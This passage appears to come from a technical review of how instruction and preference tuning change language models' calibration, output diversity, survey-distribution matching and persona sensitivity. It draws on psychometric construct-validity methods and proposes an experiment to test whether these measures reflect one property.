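A small experiment with poems hints at why preference training might narrow a model's output. People judged short poems that three of the 70-billion-parameter models wrote on four topics. They rated the base model's poem the most original on every topic, but never the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, so training on such preferences would do little to reward originality.

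### Where people agree and where they differ

Human survey answers are a better test than random numbers, because the right amount of diversity changes from question to question. *SimBench* combines 20 datasets of this kind, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. Its score compares the model's distribution $Q$ with the human distribution $P$ and with a uniform distribution $U$, using total variation distance (TVD):

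$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, and a model that always spreads its probability evenly scores 0. (In practice, the benchmark uses the average distance over a whole dataset as the denominator, because the formula breaks down when people's answers are themselves evenly spread.)

For 13 pairs of models, the researchers plotted the gain from instruction tuning against the normalised entropy of the human answers, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when all options are equally popular. The gain fell almost in a straight line as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94 across groups of questions. It reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a yes/no question, and was negative above that.

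A statistical analysis split the average effect of instruction tuning into two parts. Tuning lowered scores by 1.74 points through reduced entropy in the models' predictions, and raised them by 6.46 points in other ways, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following. The analysis relies on a linear model of existing systems, so it is weaker evidence about causes than an experiment would be.

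*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* reports such an experiment. The researchers trained models on human responses, either weighting all responses equally or giving more weight to those that people preferred. The models trained with preference weights fit human responses less well. When the researchers randomly shuffled the weights among the responses to each prompt, the fit was at least as poor, although the models no longer matched people's preferences better than the equally weighted models did. This suggests that concentrating training on some responses worsens the fit, whichever responses they are.

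SimBench took the base models' distributions from their token probabilities, but asked the instruction-tuned models to write theirs out, as in "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". When it used token probabilities for the tuned models as well, their scores were much lower and often below zero. The benefit of instruction tuning on questions where people agree is therefore in describing human answers, and it would not necessarily appear in a simulation that generated one respondent at a time.

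*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* distinguishes describing a distribution from sampling from it. When asked to describe a target distribution, an instruction-tuned model came within 0.10 of it in total variation distance on all five tasks. The base model did so on three tasks and came within 0.20 on the other two, so much of this knowledge existed before instruction tuning. Sampling, however, became less accurate as the study added more of the weight changes from instruction tuning to the base version of Qwen2.5. The average distance from the target was 0.198 with none of the changes, 0.291 with half of them, 0.459 with all of them, and 0.519 with the changes scaled up by a quarter.

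The two ways of measuring a match can lead to opposite conclusions about the same stage of training. When the models stated their distributions, preference training raised the SimBench score of OLMo-2 32B from 11.3 to 19.8 and that of the 13-billion-parameter version from −20.5 to 9.4. But the answers sampled from OLMo-2 models moved further from the target at every stage of post-training.

### Near-uniform answers

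Base models might look well matched on divisive questions only because they spread their answers evenly across the options on every question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave evidence for this before most of the studies above. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that the order and labelling of the options strongly affected the answers. In particular, models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. To cancel this out, they averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options.

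After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question. They were about as evenly split on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, where most people answer no, as on the respondent's sex, where the true split is nearly even. The instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but only the largest moved clearly closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

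These results cast doubt on claims about which groups a model represents. A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Earlier research found that base models best matched people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups had the most evenly spread answers of the income, ideology and religious groups in that survey.

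However, a uniform average does not mean that a model's answers are diverse. A model that always chooses option A will say "yes" when "yes" comes first and "no" when "no" comes first, so its adjusted answer is an even split, even though its answer to any single prompt never varies. The even split shows that the content of the question had little effect on the model, but it does not distinguish an undecided model from one that always picks the same position.

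The objection applies to the pattern in SimBench. A model that always split its answers evenly between two options would be 0.4 from the human distribution on a question where people split 90 to 10, and would match it perfectly where they split 50 to 50. It would therefore score best on divided groups without using any information about them. SimBench's base models did get closer to the human answers as human disagreement increased, as this explanation predicts.

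SimBench's scoring partly separates knowledge from hedging, because uniform answers score zero. Of its 16 ordinary base models, 13 scored above zero, so most of them had learned something about how people answer. But the best scored only 15.9, and Llama-3.1-70B scored 1.2. These scores are averages over all the questions, so they don't show whether the base models' advantage on the most divisive questions comes from knowledge or from hedging.

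Results on random numbers are weak evidence, because the right answer is uniform and a model that always answers uniformly would also pass. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* found that the base OLMo-2-7B put 99.5 per cent of its probability on valid numbers, so its near-uniform answers were not a failure to understand the question. But the same model scored only 2.6 on SimBench. Tasks where uniform guessing does badly give better evidence, such as the flight choices in *Spectrum Tuning*, on which the base Llama did better than chance.

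### A closer match with less variation between personas

Surveys can also test whether a model's answers change when the description of the respondent changes. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave six instruction-tuned models personas that specified country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and asked for each person's answers to 31 questions. They then fine-tuned the models on real answers from 14 countries, or from those countries except the United States and Australia, and tested them again on other respondents.

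They scored the match by comparing each model answer with the answer of the real person described, giving partial credit for near misses on ordered scales. The fine-tuning raised this score for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. What they call diversity is the average difference between a model's answers for personas from different countries, on the same scale. It fell sharply:

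| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, all 14 countries | After, 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The figure for real people was 37.9. At 0.5, Gemma-2 gave practically the same answers whoever it was meant to be.

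This kind of "diversity" is how far the answers move when the persona changes, not how much repeated answers to one prompt differ. It is therefore a form of metadata sensitivity, but it ignores whether the change is correct. Among the six models before fine-tuning, those with more variation matched the real respondents worse, so some of the variation that fine-tuning removed was probably wrong.

The scoring method also favours answers that vary little. Suppose 60 per cent of people in each of two countries say yes to a question. A model that always says yes matches 60 per cent of respondents and has no variation between countries. A model that draws its answers from the true distribution matches only 52 per cent, although its variation is 48, the same as for real people. Zhang, Xu and Zhang also always took each model's most likely answer. Under that rule, even a perfect predictor would say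 yes for everyone in this example. The figure for real people includes disagreements that no persona description could predict, so it is too high a target for a model that always gives its most likely answer.

Some of the results still show a real failure. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 per cent of the real respondents chose "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models gave every persona the same answer, "not very much". The researchers suggest that this middle position is a safe choice because it lies close to most people's answers. Under their scoring rule, however, always answering "somewhat" would score about 79 points on this question, while always answering "not very much" would score about 74.

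The average match improved even though the match for some groups got worse. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, fine-tuning on all 14 countries lowered Qwen2.5's score from 51.5 to 37.6, while three of the other models improved. Fine-tuning without the United States and Australia lowered all six models' scores for this group, even though Nigeria was still in the training data.

One part of SimBench checks whether a model responds correctly to group descriptions by comparing its predictions with the group's real answers. All five models tested on it scored lower for specific groups than for the general population on the same questions, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The drop was largest for groups defined by how religious they were, at 9.9 points, and smallest for groups defined by sex, at 1.2. The researchers chose questions on which groups differ strongly, so these drops are probably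 larger than they would be on an ordinary survey.

In *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuning improved every model's match and reduced its variation. But among the fine-tuned models, those with a better match did not have significantly less variation, though with only six models a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. Someone who tested only the fine-tuned models would have little reason to suspect a trade-off, and could not use the match score to tell which of them still responded to the persona.

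## How to test whether the measures reflect one property

Whether two measures correlate can depend on which models, or which versions of one model, a researcher compares, as it did for the match and variation scores in *Aligned but Flattened*. Psychologists have worked since the 1950s on how to test whether measures reflect one property, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either.

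### Constructs and scores

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect to be reflected in test scores. In one of their examples, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. Researchers can use the score to predict sweating without a theory, but they need one to claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety. That claim leads to further predictions. Scores should also rise with other people's ratings of how tense someone is, and they should be unrelated to social class and career plans, since otherwise the test might be measuring academic ambition.

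Similarly, a model's divergence from a set of survey answers is a result on one dataset. The claim that the model has kept its conditionability is about a construct, so it implies that the model will do well on other tests too.

Two tests of the same construct should correlate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that a low correlation alone can't show whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the construct. They also note that a second attribute can hide a common cause of two scores if it raises one and lowers the other. For example, sharpening an underconfident model improves its calibration but reduces the diversity of its outputs.

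A correlation can also be too high. Intelligence grows with age in children, but Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of a test item that correlated 0.95 with age in a primary school. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) required measures of the same construct to correlate with one another (convergent validity), and to do so more strongly than with measures of different constructs (discriminant validity). In a 1936 study, three subtests of a social intelligence test correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, but between 0.29 and 0.48 with subtests of general mental alertness, so there was little reason to believe in a separate social intelligence. If measures of conditionability correlate, the obvious rival explanation is general ability.

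### The one-factor model

The simplest model of a shared property treats each score as a multiple of one unobserved factor plus an error:

$$x_i = \lambda_i F + e_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is a model's score on measure $i$, $F$ is its conditionability, and the loading $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the measure depends on $F$. All scores are on a standard scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and higher is better. If the errors are unrelated to $F$ and to one another, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their loadings:

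$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j.$$

Five measures have ten correlations but only five loadings, so the model can fail. For any four measures, it implies

$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23},$$

because each of these products contains all four loadings once. With loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, all three equal 0.302. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, built a statistical test on equalities of this kind.

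Measures can all correlate positively and still reflect more than one property. Suppose perplexity and calibration correlate 0.7, diversity and distribution matching correlate 0.7, and every other pair among these four correlates 0.2. The four measures can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if a single factor explained the correlations, multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the same product each time. Here one product is 0.49 and the other two are 0.04, so a single factor cannot explain the results. This test needs at least four measures, because a single-factor model nearly always fits three and can fit practically any correlation between two.

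Before the test, diversity should be scored as the distance between the model's entropy and the data's, because more entropy is not always better. The drop in log loss from a label also needs a reference value.

Some measures also overlap by construction. The Brier score, for example, includes miscalibration and resolution as separate terms. If these two terms had equal variance across models and were uncorrelated, the Brier score would still correlate $1/\sqrt{2} = 0.71$ with miscalibration. Log loss overlaps with calibration in a similar way. A researcher can avoid the overlap by scoring calibration and log loss after recalibration separately.

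### When the measures make up the property

In the one-factor model, the property affects the scores. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, contrast this with several kinds of variable that affect the property instead. A composite is the plainest case, because it is simply a weighted sum:

$$C = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_5x_5.$$

Low correlations between the measures don't count against a composite, as with the pilot's medical examination. Removing a measure changes what the composite is, but if the measures all reflect a single factor, removing one of them only makes the estimate of that factor less precise.

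The weights are hard to choose. For example, model A might score 0.9 on its use of dates and 0.4 on matching surveys, while model B scores 0.5 and 0.7. Someone forecasting the news might give dates a weight of 0.8 and surveys 0.2, which would put A ahead by 0.80 to 0.54. Someone simulating a survey might reverse the weights, which would put B ahead by 0.66 to 0.50. Equal weights also need a reason. *Social connection and cognitive health* (2026), a review of measures in another field, says that adding up a scale's items with equal weights also assumes there is no measurement error, and that such assumptions often fail.

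Correlations can rule out a single factor but cannot prove that one exists. Stenner, Burdick and Stone argue in *Formative and Reflective Models* that correlational analysis cannot distinguish a composite from an underlying variable, and that researchers have to manipulate the supposed cause. Such manipulation is unusually practical with language models because a researcher can train the same base model in several ways.

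### Pooling base and tuned models

The easiest way to get a high correlation between two measures is to pool base and post-trained models in one sample. Suppose base models average 1 on both measures and an equal number of post-trained models average 0. If both scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group and are uncorrelated there, their correlation across the pooled sample is still about 0.86.

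The difference between the groups contributes 0.25 to the variance of each score and 0.25 to their covariance. The spread within the groups adds $0.2^2 = 0.04$ to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The pooled correlation is therefore

$$r = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.86.$$

Even if the two scores correlated −0.5 within each group, the pooled correlation would be 0.79.

The figure of 0.86 correctly describes the sample, but it mostly reflects which models have had post-training, so it would not help anyone choose between two post-trained models.

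Testing the one-factor model on the pooled sample doesn't solve the problem. If all five measures behaved this way, every correlation would be 0.86 and the model would fit perfectly, with each loading equal to 0.93. The factor would represent whether a language model had been post-trained, even if post-training had damaged five unrelated abilities.

However, a zero correlation within a group doesn't prove that the measures reflect different properties. Campbell and Fiske warn that correlations shrink when the people in a sample differ little on the trait, and the spread of 0.2 within each group might be only measurement noise. To check, a tester can measure each model twice with different questions. If the differences between tuned models appear both times but still don't correlate across measures, the differences are real and the measures reflect different properties.

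Pooling base and tuned models also assumes that the measures have the same loadings in both groups. *A widely used corporate digital-transformation index is not fully measurement-invariant* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between companies. If calibration depends strongly on the factor in base models but hardly at all in tuned ones, the same calibration score means different things in each group.

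### Models, checkpoints and recipes

Two quantities can correlate in one direction across individuals and in the opposite direction within each individual. Faster typists may make fewer mistakes than slower ones, even though any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, a correlation between two measures across language models may not hold within a single model.

| Comparison | What a correlation would show | Main difficulty |
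|---|---|---|
| Finished models | Whether one score can replace another when choosing a model | Size, family and post-training affect many scores at once |
| Checkpoints of one model | Whether a fall in one score can warn a developer about another | Scores that drift steadily during training correlate whatever the cause |
| Training recipes applied to one base model | Whether changing one score's cause also changes the other | Recipes often differ in several ways |

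If two scores both fall in a straight line over 20 checkpoints, their correlation is exactly 1, but this is hardly better evidence that they measure one property than a single before-and-after comparison. Correlating the *changes* from one checkpoint to the next is more informative. If calibration falls mostly in the first thousand steps and diversity falls mostly in the last thousand, they probably have different immediate causes.

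Comparing recipes comes closest to an experiment. Cronbach and Meehl consider retesting after a deliberate intervention more powerful than retesting after uncontrolled events. In their example, pupils are coached for an intelligence test. If coaching improves their intellectual work at school as well as their scores, the scores should have risen, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

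A developer can do something close to coaching a language model for the test by relabelling its stated confidence, for example by changing every "90 per cent" to "70 per cent". This may lower the ECE a lot without changing any other answer the model gives. The lower ECE would not be evidence of better conditioning, so a useful study would include relabelling as a control. Even small changes to a training recipe can move the measures in opposite directions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, smaller batches improved distribution matching but worsened log loss.

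### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so size can create correlations between otherwise unrelated scores. Kearns (2025) examined this in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 sets of multiple-choice problems in BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

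The average correlation between the 19 scores was 0.64. An ordinary factor analysis found a dominant factor that accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tasks shared. The logarithm of the number of parameters explained 47 per cent of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is a proxy for size and not a general ability.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It lets size influence every factor, and it replaces the straight-line relationship between factor and score with an S-shaped one that allows for guessing. If $B$ is a model's accuracy and $c$ the accuracy of random guesses, the analysis uses a rescaled version of

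$$\log\frac{B-c}{1-B}.$$

Three main factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, judgements such as recognising sarcasm, and reasoning over many steps.

The thesis's evidence for its conclusion about size is weaker than this suggests. The S-shaped transformation split the variance into 41, 37 and 14 per cent even without the size term, so the transformation removed the dominant factor. Adding size improved two criteria that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of absolute fit. The structured model predicted scores on left-out tasks with a lower average error than an existing method (1.16 compared with 1.47), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). When Kearns removed the effect of size from each score, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size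 explains some of what the tasks have in common, but apparently not most of it.

The same problem would affect the five measures of conditioning. If perplexity and metadata sensitivity each correlated 0.7 with model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ with each other. This is the product rule of the one-factor model with size as the factor, so a good fit doesn't identify the factor.

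Statistically removing the effect of model size could also remove part of the property being tested, because larger models may really be better at conditioning. In *MAPLE*, larger models switched correctly between countries much more often, which suggests that they are. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model avoids this problem, because the two have the same size.

### A grid of properties and methods

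Every score reflects both the property of interest and the method of measuring it, so two scores can correlate because they share a method. Campbell and Fiske give the example of a study of 57 people's attitudes. In interviews, attitudes to fathers and to bosses correlated 0.64, which seemed to show a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. The interview and checklist scores for attitudes to bosses correlated −0.10.

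Their remedy is to measure several properties by several methods and compare all the correlations. For language models, questions with fixed answer options allow every property to have three readings:

| Property | From token probabilities | From repeated samples | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Probability of the answer that occurred | Share of samples with that answer | Probability the model states for it |
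| Calibration | Probability of the chosen answer | Share of samples that agree | Stated confidence |
| Diversity | Entropy of the probabilities | Entropy of the samples | Entropy of the stated percentages |
| Distribution matching | Divergence of the probabilities from the target | Divergence of the sample frequencies | Divergence of the stated percentages |
| Metadata sensitivity | Change in the probabilities with the label | Change in the frequencies | Change in the stated percentages |

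These 15 scores have 105 correlations between them. Fifteen are between scores that measure the same property by different methods, 30 are between scores that measure different properties by the same method, and 60 are between scores that share neither property nor method. If the properties are separate, the same-property correlations should be the highest. If they are really one property, the correlations between scores that share neither should be about as high as the same-property ones, once the researcher allows for the reliability of each score. If the same-method correlations are high and the rest are low, the scores mostly reflect the method.

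Token probabilities and repeated samples are not independent measures, because samples drawn at a temperature of 1 follow the token probabilities. If the prompt is the same and the model answers directly, the two differ only by sampling noise. Comparing either one with the model's stated answers is a more demanding test, because earlier results show that tuned models can describe distributions they can't sample from.

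Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a grid of this shape for five traits, including caution and verbosity, but used different methods from those in the table. Each model answered a questionnaire about itself 30 times, people rated samples of its open-ended replies, and other language models rated the replies too.

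The questionnaire's answers were stable and consistent within each trait, but this did not ensure that its scores agreed with other measures. Its scores correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of the same traits, while the ratings by people and by language models correlated 0.51. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between the questionnaire and people's ratings.

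One of the traits, responsiveness, also shows how the one-factor model can fail with only three measures. The questionnaire correlated 0.53 with the language models' ratings, which correlated 0.59 with people's ratings, but the questionnaire and people's ratings correlated only 0.18. Under a single factor, the squared loading of the language models' ratings would have to be

$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.59}{0.18} = 1.74,$$

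which is impossible, because no loading on this scale can be greater than 1. Even so, Contreras could not reject a single factor. With 25 models, the uncertainty in the three correlations was large enough for the violation to be an accident.

Calculating two scores from the same answers is a much weaker check. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked models to advise a household on whether to vote for a tax that would pay for cleaner water. Two ways of estimating the highest acceptable tax from the same votes broadly agreed, but asking for that amount directly gave different results. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, always advised voting yes at $3,000 a year, yet gave median answers between $575 and $1,650 when asked for the highest acceptable tax.

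### How many models are enough

With 15 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with almost anything from no relationship to a very strong one. The usual calculation transforms the correlation to

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} = 0.549,$$

which has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{15-3} = 0.289$. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.81. With 50 models the interval would be 0.26 to 0.68, and with 100 it would be 0.34 to 0.63.

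Models from one family share data, architecture and training methods, so they are not independent. If the 15 models came from five families and the three in each family had nearly identical scores, there would be only five independent observations, and the interval would run from −0.68 to 0.96. Contreras, whose 25 models came from 17 developers, estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. He also repeated the analysis leaving out one family at a time, which shows whether one developer's models are responsible for a result.

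Noise in the scores also weakens correlations. The expected correlation between two measures is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. If the reliabilities were 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.8 would be expected to fall to 0.51. Testers can improve reliability by using more questions, which is much easier than finding more families of models.

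### A study that could separate the three answers

A suitable experiment could start with 12 open base models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters, each from a different family. The researchers would train four versions of each, with the same amount of data:

- One version learns from prompts with a single good answer, as in much instruction tuning.
- Another learns from survey questions whose answers appear in the proportions that people gave.
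- Preference training produces a third, using comparisons of better and worse responses.
- The last learns to predict news articles with verified outlets and dates.

If each run took as long as those in *Spectrum Tuning*, the 48 runs would take about 3,100 to 5,800 hours on a single graphics processor. The researchers would save several checkpoints from each run and include the relabelling of stated confidence as a control. To test separately whether one score can replace another among finished models, they would also measure at least 50 pairs, each consisting of a base model and its developer's tuned version.

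Researchers would give all models new questions with fixed options and known human answers for different countries and years, in all three readings of the grid. A second set of tests would compare correct, missing and wrong labels on news articles published after the training data ended. The researchers would randomly split the questions in half and take one measure from each half, so that luck with particular questions couldn't make two scores agree. They would also record each model's general ability and share of valid answers, and write down their predictions before looking at the results.

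The main data would be the change in each version's scores from those of its own base model. If there is one property and a recipe changes it by $d$, each score should change by about $\lambda_i d$, where $\lambda_i$ is that measure's loading. A recipe that lowers a measure with a loading of 0.9 by 0.9 standard deviations should lower one with a loading of 0.6 by about 0.6. The same ratios should hold for every recipe, so training on survey answers alone should also improve the model's response to the date of a news article. This pattern would be strong evidence for a single property if one factor also fit well among base models and among tuned models separately, in all three readings, and if the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for general ability.

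If the measures reflect separate properties, different kinds of training would change different measures. Training on dated news might improve the use of dates but not survey matching, and training on surveys might do the reverse. Calibration scores from different readings would also agree with each other more than with diversity scores. Finding this pattern in most of the 12 families would be much stronger evidence of separate properties than a low correlation, which noise could also explain.

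If the properties are separate, a composite might still be useful, but the correlations between its parts can't show whether it is. To find out, the researchers would have to choose a use, fit the weights on half of the families, and check whether the weighted total predicts success at that use in the other half better than the best single measure. If the best weights for forecasting and for simulating surveys were very different, that would support having two indices rather than one general score of conditionability.

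The experiment could also fail to support any of the three. If even readings of the same property disagreed, the researchers would have to choose among the explanations Cronbach and Meehl give for a failed prediction: the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the study may not have tested the theory properly. If they changed the test or the theory to fit the results, they would need to check the new version against new data, preferably from model families not used in the first study.

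## What it means when a model scores well on some measures and badly on others

A post-trained model may have, for example, good calibration and poor diversity. At least four ordinary faults can produce mixed scores like these. Each needs a different repair, so a tester can look for the cause by trying the repairs.

### Four causes and their tests

Plain sharpening is the easiest to test for, because a higher sampling temperature reverses it. At temperature $T$ the model's probabilities become

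$$q_T(y) \propto q(y)^{1/T}.$$

In the example of the two newspapers, the sharpened model gives odds of 99 to 1 where the true odds are 9 to 1. A temperature of $\ln 99/\ln 9 = 2.09$ turns it into the ideal model for both papers. But changing the temperature never changes which answer is most likely, and the label-blind model stays at 0.5 at any temperature. The tester should choose one temperature on half of the questions and check it on the other half, since a separate temperature for each question could hide other faults.

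Post-training may also change the model's prior over meanings while leaving its wording intact, a distinction that Springer and colleagues drew. Suppose a newspaper's editorials cover ten topics equally often, but the model gives taxes a probability of 0.91 and each other topic 0.01. Its loss on the choice of topic is then 1.85 nats higher than necessary. If the tester names the topic in the prompt, this excess disappears, and any other excess comes from the wording. Raising the temperature is a poor fix because it applies to every token, so a temperature high enough to even out the topics would also make the sentences incoherent.

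Some failures come only from the prompt's format. Base models often give invalid answers until the prompt contains a few examples, and a tuned model may do badly without its usual chat markers. Adding examples or switching between plain and chat formats tests whether the format is the cause.

If none of these repairs works, the model may have lost information. Light retraining can test this, but it can teach the model new information as well as uncover what it already had, so the tester should retrain on some newspapers and test on others. The tester can also train a probe to predict the newspaper's name from the network's internal states. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it.

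### Where one temperature is enough

Temperature works well for calibration on multiple-choice questions. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrated tuned models without using correct answers, taking each model's base version as a reference. They compared the two versions layer by layer, converting each layer's internal state into probabilities for the answer options. When both versions chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through most of the network, and the tuned version ended up more confident. The probabilities diverged sharply at one layer when the versions chose different answers.

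Luo and colleagues then picked a single temperature for each tuned model. It had to bring the final probabilities closer to the base model's, and also match how gradually the base model settled on an answer in the layers after the split. These are the expected calibration errors on MMLU, in per cent:

| Tuned model | Uncorrected | Temperature from the base model | Temperature from correct answers |
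|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Most of the miscalibration was therefore overconfidence that could be corrected by adjusting one number. That correction does not necessarily restore the base model's distribution, because ECE depends only on the chosen answer. The layer-by-layer results are also hard to interpret. Two models that give different answers must diverge at some layer, so the point of divergence shows where the change happens but not whether the tuned model lost anything.

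### Where it is not

Random numbers are a stricter test of sharpening because they show the whole distribution. The paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* calculates the probability of each number by multiplying the probability of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops. Otherwise, the probability of 1 would include every answer that begins with 1, such as 17. Base models received a prompt with two worked examples, and tuned models received a chat prompt with the reply already begun as "Answer: ", so that both had to produce a number next.

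If tuning only sharpened a model's distribution, the most likely number would stay the same and become more likely. When the range was 1 to 30, the most likely number changed in 12 of the 15 pairs of base and tuned models. The base Gemma-3-4B gave 17 a probability of 3.1 per cent, slightly less than an even share, and its tuned version gave it 99.96 per cent. A small difference in the prompt could change which number is most likely when a model's distribution is nearly uniform, so many of these changes are weak evidence against plain sharpening. The change in Qwen3-1.7B is harder to explain this way, because its base version clearly favoured 17 and its tuned version gave it only 0.04 per cent.

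The kinds of number that models avoid are more informative. Base models returned the lowest and highest numbers in the range 30 to 60 per cent as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never returned them. Sharpening could explain this, since it exaggerates any existing avoidance. But base models returned multiples of ten, excluding the ends of the range, 0.92 to 1.12 times as often as a uniform choice would, while tuned models returned them only 0 to 0.12 times as often. Sharpening can't exaggerate an avoidance that the base models don't have, so tuning seems to have added this one. The result is most reliable for the range 1 to 100, which has nine such multiples, and least reliable for 1 to 20, which has one.

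The study also shows that a model can score well despite failing to follow the answer format. The base Mistral-7B came closer to a uniform distribution than any other model, but it put only 2.7 per cent of its probability on valid answers.

### Calibrated but not diverse

A model can score well on some measures and badly on others because of how the measures are defined. Suppose the prompt asks for the name of any US state. A model that outputs "Texas" with probability 0.99 and otherwise outputs another state is always right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.01. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all 50 states is also always right, but it assigns each answer a probability of only 0.02, so its ECE is 0.98. ECE measured this way penalises diversity whenever a question has several right answers.

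A loss of diversity can also be an improvement if the lost outputs were mistakes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested for this on Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from each stage of training. They drew 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model and measured how far apart the outputs were in meaning. On six tasks with checkable answers, they repeated the measurement using only the correct outputs. This left 83 per cent of the fall in diversity on a test of following instructions, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 38 per cent and under 10 per cent on two programming tests.

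They also tried to separate the effects of the training data, the training method and the output format. One line of models, Think, learned first from the written reasoning of two teacher models. Another, Instruct, started from the first Think checkpoint and then learned from examples with more varied sources. Both then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, had reinforcement learning alone. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

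| Line | Learning from examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct, the two main lines, went through the same sequence of methods but lost diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, especially Think's reliance on two teachers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because Instruct had further training after starting from a model that had already lost diversity. RL-Zero kept most of its diversity but solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think.

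When the Think models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, their accuracy fell, but diversity recovered on almost no tasks. The reasoning format is therefore an unlikely cause of the lost diversity, though other features of the prompt remain untested.

Their results on stories suggest a changed prior over meanings. From the base model to the final Think model, an index of word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Plain sharpening should have reduced word variety too. But every model wrote at a temperature of 0.6, at which base models may repeat themselves, and that could explain the base model's low word variety. Giving each model the same list of plots to write up would be a more direct test.

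### Diverse but poorly matched

A model with this profile produces outputs that vary enough but fall in the wrong places. For example, in *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B to draw numbers from distributions described in the prompt. On the eight binomial and Poisson distributions that stayed hardest after further training, the spread of the model's numbers was typically 7 to 15 times too large, yet its Poisson numbers averaged only about a tenth of the correct value.

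To find the cause, a tester can divide the error into two parts: probability on outcomes that should almost never occur, and wrong proportions among the plausible ones. For the four Poisson distributions, nearly all of the original error (98 per cent) was of the first kind. An error like this may come from misunderstanding which answers the question allows. Arabi and colleagues checked for this on five other families of distribution by removing every impossible answer and rescaling the rest. The typical error hardly changed, going from 0.589 to 0.600. (Their error is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance that a perfect sampler would show by luck.)

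More varied output does not help a model that has this fault. When the model was trained with a reward for valid answers and a bonus for entropy, its typical error on most of the training distributions rose from 0.477 to 0.663.

### Able to state a distribution but not to sample from it

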